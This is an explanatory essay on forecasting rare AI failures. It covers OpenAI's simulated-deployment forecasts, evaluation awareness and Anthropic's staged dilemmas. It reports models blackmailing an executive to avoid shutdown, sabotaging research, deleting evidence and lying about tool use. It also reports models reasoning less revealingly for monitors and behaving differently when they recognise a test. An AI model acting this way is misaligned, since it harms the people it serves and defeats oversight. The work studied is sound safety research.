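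In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in stages, without needing access to the model's internals. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, search among similar prompts for worse ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, six stages reach a severity that only one prompt in a million would produce. But the prompts are artificial strings generated by a random procedure, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often failures will occur in deployment.

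Testers can use stratified sampling on real conversations, which means dividing them into groups, sampling each group separately, and weighting the results by group size. Suppose the medicine company has a million transcripts and a classifier marks 10,000 of them as risky. A pharmacist reads 1,000 of these and finds 100 wrong doses, then reads 1,000 of the others and finds none. The estimated failure rate is 1% × 10% + 99% × 0%, or 0.1%. A random sample of 2,000 would have contained about two failures, so the company now has far more to investigate. But by the rule of three, the failure rate among the unmarked transcripts could still be as high as 0.3%, in which case they would contain most of the failures.

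OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluation. Testers can estimate a failure rate from data chosen this way only if they know how likely each item was to be chosen and weight it accordingly. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of automated comment labelling, describes guarding against a poor classifier by drawing a fixed share of the sample purely at random. If that share is a fifth, the variance is at most about five times that of an ordinary random sample.

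### A forecast without a cause

The line depends only on the ten highest scores, not on the content of the prompts. If the medicine company used it, ten high scores caused by the misprinted leaflet would give the same forecast as ten identical scores caused by confusion over units. To find the cause, the company would have to change the prompts and measure their elicitation probabilities again. These probabilities can show that a change made a failure a hundred times less likely, even if neither version ever failed during testing.

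Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording can have far larger effects than this. For the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one hateful request rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Several words changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which changes raised the chance.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes estimating the probability of rare events from exploring what they are like. Importance sampling helps with both by producing many failures to read, but those failures come from an altered model. Although the importance weights correct for how often the altered model fails, they can't show that the original model would fail for the same reasons. An investigator still has to test any suspected cause on the original.

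## OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-5.4

OpenAI draws its test cases from real conversations, whereas an AI model wrote the prompts in Anthropic's experiments. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses an unreleased model to replay old ChatGPT conversations and counts the failures. The researchers tested the method on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in March 2026, and later compared the method's forecasts with the model's behaviour in real use.

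### Replaying old conversations

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each chosen message. The new model then writes its own reply, a step known as resampling. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They then freeze the instructions for the grader, another AI model that checks the replies for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

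For the medicine company, this would mean asking the updated chatbot last month's questions and having the pharmacist check the new answers. The method generates only one new reply in each conversation, so it doesn't account for what a user might have asked next after getting a different reply. However, simulating several turns made little difference in early experiments.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split equally among GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

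The sample includes only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, and other companies' software that calls the models directly. The researchers applied the same filter to the real conversations they used to check the forecasts, so even a perfect match would show only that the method works for the users and tasks that remained.

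### Three registered hypotheses

The team publicly registered its forecasts and the rules for judging them on 6 March 2026, and again on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Public registration makes it hard to adjust the forecasts or the rules to fit the results. The team made its final forecasts after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April.

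The main hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, GPT-5.2. The results did not support it. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates of misbehaviour in real use better than OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers turned these test results into forecasts by fitting a line relating past results to past rates in real use. The simulation did better on six of the nine behaviours the tests cover. If neither method were better, each of the nine differences could just as easily have gone the other way, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. In 24 of them, or 4.7%, the simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one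 observed. This is just under the usual 5% cut-off, but the researchers do not count the result as confirmation because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's replies. An audit of real conversations found none. The threshold is based on the assumption that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If at most ten new behaviours are that common, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The assumption about the audit is harder to check, because the four deployments contained only one significant new behaviour for it to find.

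### Losing to "no change"

The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

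The registered score measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is right. When a behaviour occurs K times in N replies, a forecast rate of p scores −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)), and lower scores are better. K multiplies log p, so mistakes about common behaviours raise the score the most. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and it worsened the simulation's score more than the forecast for calculator hacking did, though that one was too low by a factor of 21.

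Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have beaten "no change" on average. That category is one of the hardest to grade. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may produce false positives in it. The test of the main hypothesis might therefore have come out differently with a better grader, but it would be wrong to drop the category after seeing the result.

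Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and that the simulation has a bias that matters most when little changes. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in 8 of 11 cases. Among the rest, it was closer in 3 of 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because selecting behaviours that changed guarantees that GPT-5.2's rate is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. A developer also can't tell before release which behaviours will change. But large increases matter most to a developer, and assuming no change always misses them, whereas the simulation predicted almost exactly how much more GPT-5.4 would lie about tools.

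### Up or down?

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself. Across three releases, the behaviours that both methods cover had 13 changes of at least 1.5 times. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these (92%) and the Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). For all 27 changes, including smaller ones, the simulation was right on 20 and the Challenging Prompts on 16.

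Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts in the smaller group concern extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not indicate whether the real rate would rise or fall. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 while the test score stayed perfect.

Across 60 forecasts, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

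OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15 per 100,000. The largest errors are roughly ten times bigger.

OpenAI had already used an early version of the forecasts at the release, when its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cited them as a sign that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then both became about three times as common as with GPT-5.2. Whether those increases are "very significant" also depends on the absolute rates, and the model still lied about tools in only about one reply in 480.

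### The test environment and the users

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulator doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To tell these two causes apart, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations from its own deployment. This let them make three comparisons.

| Rates compared | What differs |
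|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 simulated on its own users' conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | The test environment |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2 users' conversations, and on its own users' conversations | The conversations |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2 users' conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

This applies Mill's method of difference to the errors in a forecast. The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. For example, if the simulator halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast will be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the real rate, which is closer than the 0.5 the simulator would have produced using conversations from the actual deployment.

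The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they ran the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. Some tools, such as web search, are also hard to reproduce because their results depend on the outside world. The users' conversations, by contrast, had little time to change, since the older ones dated from December and January and the new ones from March.

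Rates also drift during a single model's deployment. A typical behaviour's rate varied more within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next, so sampling only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts. But OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the drift.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI simulated both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same conversations. Distortions that affect both models equally then cancel out, leaving the effect of changing the model. OpenAI also checked the simulator by comparing simulated GPT-5.5 with the real one. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI had changed the simulator so much that it could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.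 A developer that keeps improving its method needs to keep the old version running long enough to check its forecasts.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new form of misalignment that OpenAI found in ChatGPT across these releases. The researchers later audited simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that such an audit would have revealed the behaviour before the release.

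OpenAI traced the behaviour in GPT-5.1 to a training bug, but that explanation does not give the rate for any later model. GPT-5.2 still showed the behaviour in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast would have seemed to confirm the assumption that the behaviour would fade once OpenAI had found the bug.

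Explaining why the forecast was so low would not explain why the model behaves this way. The change in conversations can account for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the test environment, meaning the software, the tools and everything else that differed from real use, must account for a factor of at least 8. Perhaps GPT-5.4 had fewer chances to misuse the browser in the simulator, but Williams and colleagues do not report changing the parts of the environment one at a time.

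The counts also don't show why the behaviour became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Later training may have strengthened something the bug left behind, or a new fault may have produced the same behaviour.

A category's name can contain a causal claim. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI calls what is apparently the same behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which attributes a motive to the model. The later definition describes only what the model does, which a grader can count from transcripts. To establish the motive, researchers would have to vary the need for citations and see whether the behaviour changed.

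An underestimate this large could also stop an audit from finding a new behaviour. At 1.7 per 100,000, a behaviour would appear about three times in 200,000 simulated conversations, fewer than the ten that the researchers assume are enough for the audit to notice it. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, the audit might have missed it.

### How often did the conversations look like tests?

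A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Finding out how much this awareness changes a model's behaviour requires experiments that alter the awareness. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure how often it arises.

OpenAI gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

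A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. "Metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% and 76% of the alignment tests. In the simulated conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

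The match is close partly because a simulated conversation is identical to a real one until the last reply. GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in these conversations. In a forecast made before release, an older model would have written them, and the new model might detect the difference.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running commands and contacting other services, and the results depend on the state of systems outside the conversation. Rebuilding those systems is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

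OpenAI's solution is to have a second AI model invent the tools' responses. The researchers tried this with about 120,000 tasks that the company's own employees had given to Codex. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulating model had none of this extra information, the other model picked the simulated continuation as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

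This result depends on the judge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the new model as the judge, and the simulated version won only 42% of the time. A convincing transcript doesn't guarantee a correct failure rate, so the accuracy of the forecasts matters more, and they have had some success. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol.

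### Forecasts from public chats

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat, a public dataset, instead. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team resampled 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

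Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a much bigger weakness. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work as for the others. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

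Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use. The conversations were at least a year older than the model, and their original replies came from models without this behaviour. Generating new replies with GPT-5.1 was enough to produce the behaviour, which is good evidence that it came from the model and not from a change in users' habits.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found any problem in their WildChat replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages high-stakes situations, the two rankings were nearly identical. Ordinary chats may contain information about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

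### Changing use, imperfect graders and very rare failures

Williams and colleagues say each forecast is conditional on the mix of conversations they sampled. A new app, a world event or the start of a school term can change that mix. Their results come from similar models released a few months apart, and they warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

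The forecasts also depend on the graders. Many judgements about deception rely on the model's chain of thought, and future models may write down less of their reasoning or learn to disguise it. This already complicates the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor, which reads the chain of thought, flagged Astra less often, but OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Some of the 53% reduction could therefore come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour.

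OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Stratified sampling could improve those odds, but only for failures that the old conversations can trigger. If people start asking a new model to do something its predecessor could not do, the old conversations may contain no such requests.

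## Claude in staged dilemmas: when a model recognises the test or is trained towards it

Developers also stage dangerous situations that are unlikely to appear in old conversations. In the best-known examples, from 2025, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they could protect themselves or their assigned goals by doing something harmful.

In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has a standing goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. The model can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in scenarios like this. According to VentureBeat, leading models used blackmail at rates between 65% and 96%.

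### What a blackmail rate estimates

These percentages estimate how often a model blackmails someone in that particular scenario. As with the misprinted leaflet, the rate in deployment also depends on how often the situation comes up, which nobody knows. A real situation might also offer the model more alternatives to blackmail. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it has never seen Claude do anything comparable in the real world.

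Anthropic did not choose the scenarios as a random sample. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment-science team, who said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers.

Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. It ran about 52,000 prompts on each model, and Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in two of them. This may not be stronger evidence than a benchmark of 520 prompts with no failures, because the system card for a related model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison also quotes, describes the suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. If the variants of each scenario always passed or failed together, the 52,000 prompts would count as only three tests. Passing three dilemmas drawn at random from a wider set would still allow a failure rate of up to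 63% across that set.

### Signs that the model notices

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, can also make the results of staged tests misleading. In an early measurement from 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, according to Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. The ability grows with a model's size, and GPT-5.2 later correctly classified nearly all of OpenAI's conventional tests.

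The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test, unprompted, in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at classifying scenarios as tests or real use when asked, so it seems to have been more inclined to think about being tested, rather than better at detecting it. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

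In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI model invents a scenario and plays the other parts while the model being tested responds. To make the audits more realistic, the researchers added a filter that rejected obviously implausible messages. This reduced signs that the tested model recognised the test by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

Claude models rarely do anything harmful after saying that they are in a test, but this doesn't prove that recognising the test prevents harm. The most outlandish scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

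Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether six openly available models recognised tests without saying so. Given a random test prompt and a random real one, they could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time using only a model's internal activity. The models hinted at being tested in at most 6.1% of their answers, and the internal signal for a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would contain such a hint. The signal may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested. But a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it didn't recognise one.

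### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal processing to find out whether awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. A language model represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in the space of possible activations correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers can weaken a concept by pushing the activations in the opposite direction.

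The researchers chose 14 directions, or vectors, that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can often interpret. Four of these ten features, including one for fake or suspicious content, had become more active on the staged tests as training went on. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for a sentence announcing a real scenario from those for a sentence announcing a fictional one.

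They then suppressed the vectors while the model worked through three sets of staged dilemmas.

| Test | Unaltered model mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, vectors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dilemmas (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

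On the synthetic dilemmas, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often, but only some of these suppressions led to harmful actions. In one dilemma, the model has been sharing its company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to uncover the files. The unaltered model refused to delete the files, but with one vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. The unaltered model had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to its refusal.

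The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the synthetic dilemmas and over 40% of the research sabotage ones. If suppressing the worst vector removed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and did nothing else, that awareness would account for roughly four fifths of its improvement over Sonnet 4 on the synthetic dilemmas, but only a small part of its improvement on research sabotage. The true shares could be larger if some awareness remained, or smaller if suppressing the vector also affected behaviour in other ways.

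Anthropic repeated the experiment on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training. This version mentioned tests less often than the final model, and suppressing the vectors increased its harmful actions more. In some cases, its rate of harmful actions on the synthetic dilemmas rose above Sonnet 4's. Later training therefore improved the model's behaviour, at least on these tests, in a way that didn't depend on the same awareness of being tested.

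In the automated audits, some vectors also increased harmful behaviour. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test and refused to run a fictional mine. When the feature for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, it kept maximising production even after learning that runoff was poisoning nearby villages. In most of the failures, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic therefore suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles, and found no evidence that it was trying to deceive its testers.

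### Did the intervention change only the awareness?

This is stronger causal evidence than the correlation because the prompts and weights stayed the same and only the activations changed. But the unaltered model had taken no harmful actions in these dilemmas, so the rate of harmful actions could only go up. Any disturbance strong enough to damage the model's judgement might have raised it.

The researchers therefore also pushed the model along ten randomly chosen features, at the same strength as the suspected ones. This reduced mentions of a test by less than the suspected features did, and it produced no harmful actions. This is good evidence that pushing along the suspected features did more than damage the model in a general way. The control is weaker for the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers didn't match their strength to that of the random features. They also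 chose the strengths by trial and error, aiming for large effects without making the answers incoherent.

Random features can't rule out that a vector represents both awareness of a test and ethical behaviour. If it does, suppressing the vector would directly make the model less ethical, even if awareness had no influence on ethics. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because its prompt pairs never mention good or bad conduct, but says it can't definitively exclude the possibility.

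Feng and colleagues found this kind of overlap in QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when a model wrote about being tested, then held each neuron at its usual level. Across several models and benchmarks, the share of answers mentioning a test fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to random neurons, matched in number and position, had little effect.

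QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in answers that had never mentioned a test. The researchers then repeated the intervention but kept the part of the neurons' output in the direction associated with refusal. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned, so that share of the original drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. If Claude's vectors overlap in the same way, the 9% overstates the effect of awareness. It is unclear how far this applies, because Claude is a different model and refusing a harmful request is different from turning down a chance to delete evidence.

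Another useful control is a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations, so researchers can check whether suppressing awareness of the test brings out the behaviour they trained into the model. Feng and colleagues report that steering one such model made its behaviour in tests more like its behaviour in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a sign of the test. Researchers could also suppress the vectors during ordinary conversations. If harmful behaviour also rose there, the vectors would probably be affecting something besides awareness of a test.

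Anthropic collected ten answers from the earlier version of the model to each of the 100 synthetic dilemmas. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four main features only weakly predicted which were harmful. The suppression results suggest that these features influence the model's behaviour, but their natural variation explains little of why the model misbehaved in one run and behaved well in another.

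### Later models

Anthropic did not publish full results from the staged suite for Haiku 4.5. In the passage Willison quotes, the company says it didn't trust the results to represent real extreme situations because the model recognised all three scenarios so often. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of another leading model for a similar reason.

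Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of awareness of being tested, including reasoning about how someone would grade the work, and the model didn't always state this awareness.

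The results still have some value. The blogger Zvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for that model's better scores, because it also improved in situations that looked identical to deployment. This is a good argument where it applies, but the most extreme dilemmas are the hardest to make look ordinary. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Claude did when it took real computer systems for simulated ones.

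### Why did Claude turn to blackmail?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates three possible explanations for why the Claude 4 models behaved so badly in the staged tests. Safety training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, training for other skills might have carried over badly, or safety training might have had a gap. At the time, safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and contained no examples of an agent using tools.

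They think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. In their account, when a model faces a situation its safety training didn't cover, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. It treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AI systems often do in science fiction.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model behaves worse when it sees itself as a different character. However, it still did so quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

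Much of the other evidence comes from repairs that worked, such as training on stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the harmful behaviour. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish the original cause, because extra safety training could also outweigh a bad habit the model learned while being trained to code. Kutasov and colleagues also report that the improvements survived reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But they used only training environments aimed at preventing harm, so this is weak evidence about how training for other skills would affect the improvements.

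### Training on the test's own dilemmas

To reduce harmful behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of training scenarios resembling the staged tests, each offering an unethical way to reach a goal. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the unethical option. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then asked the model writing the training responses to think carefully about ethics and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training on its answers. The new responses worked much better than the earlier ones. They made the same choice but were more likely to explain the values behind it.

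The most successful dataset puts the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. A user might ask for help with a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table shows the average rate across three staged tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
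|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists and is more likely to explain its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The training's effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice, not only its topic. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

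### What the separate audits found

A low rate of misalignment on the staged tests could mean that the model had become safer in general, or only in dilemmas of that kind. To find out which, Kutasov and colleagues gave the models an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the staged tests had nearly eliminated misalignment on those tests, but had not reduced it in the wider assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in that assessment.

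This is the problem of "safe" and "saferous" again. Every training situation resembled the staged tests, and the behaviour did not carry over far beyond such situations. Once a developer has trained on such cases, a good result in the staged tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

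Only two of Anthropic's released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, received this training. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5 did score more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's main audit measure of misalignment, so other changes to its training may have helped more broadly.

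In the suppression experiments, Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful actions in the financial-crime scenarios even with its awareness suppressed, which Anthropic took as a good sign. But a model that has practised refusing in similar dilemmas might keep refusing whether or not it recognises a test. We can't tell from the experiment whether the result reflects that narrow habit or a more general improvement. The synthetic dilemmas were even closer to the training, since Anthropic drew them from a very similar set.

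Training Sonnet 4.5 towards the test may have made the model more likely to recognise it. Anthropic doesn't fully understand why the model mentioned tests so often, but expects that safety training on behaviour similar to what the tests covered contributed.

### Training on principles and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution directly. They trained models on AI-written documents about it and on fictional stories in which AIs behaved well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This experiment started from a different model than the one in the table, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

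The researchers trained several versions of a small model and then gave each one reinforcement learning. The versions that had been trained on the constitution kept their advantage afterwards, both on the staged tests and on a short version of the automated audit. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety-training chats and made the instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the staged tests improved slightly faster. This fits the idea that the original training had been too narrow.

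It is less clear why the stories work. The researchers wrote many of them to show an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries or stays calm under criticism. They say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. They could test this by comparing two sets of stories that differ only in whether the AI shows good mental health.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments with similar dilemmas are an example of this, while the advice and the stories are partial exceptions.

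Developers can also weaken a test by using it to choose between training methods, even if they don't train on anything like it. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and used the staged tests to see which worked best. The best score out of many attempts may partly reflect luck or a peculiarity of the test. A good result on the separate audit makes this less worrying, but the audit will have the same problem if developers repeatedly use it to make such choices.

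Publication is another source of contamination. Sonnet 4 was pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so it could not have learned about them at that stage. Later models' training data may include descriptions of the scenarios and of the responses people wanted. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the staged tests without direct training on similar dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result on the current tests does not guarantee that it is safe in every situation. To predict how the next model will behave, a developer needs some new scenarios that were not used to train it or to choose how to train it.

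## ChatGPT's flattery and goblins: tracing failures to reward signals

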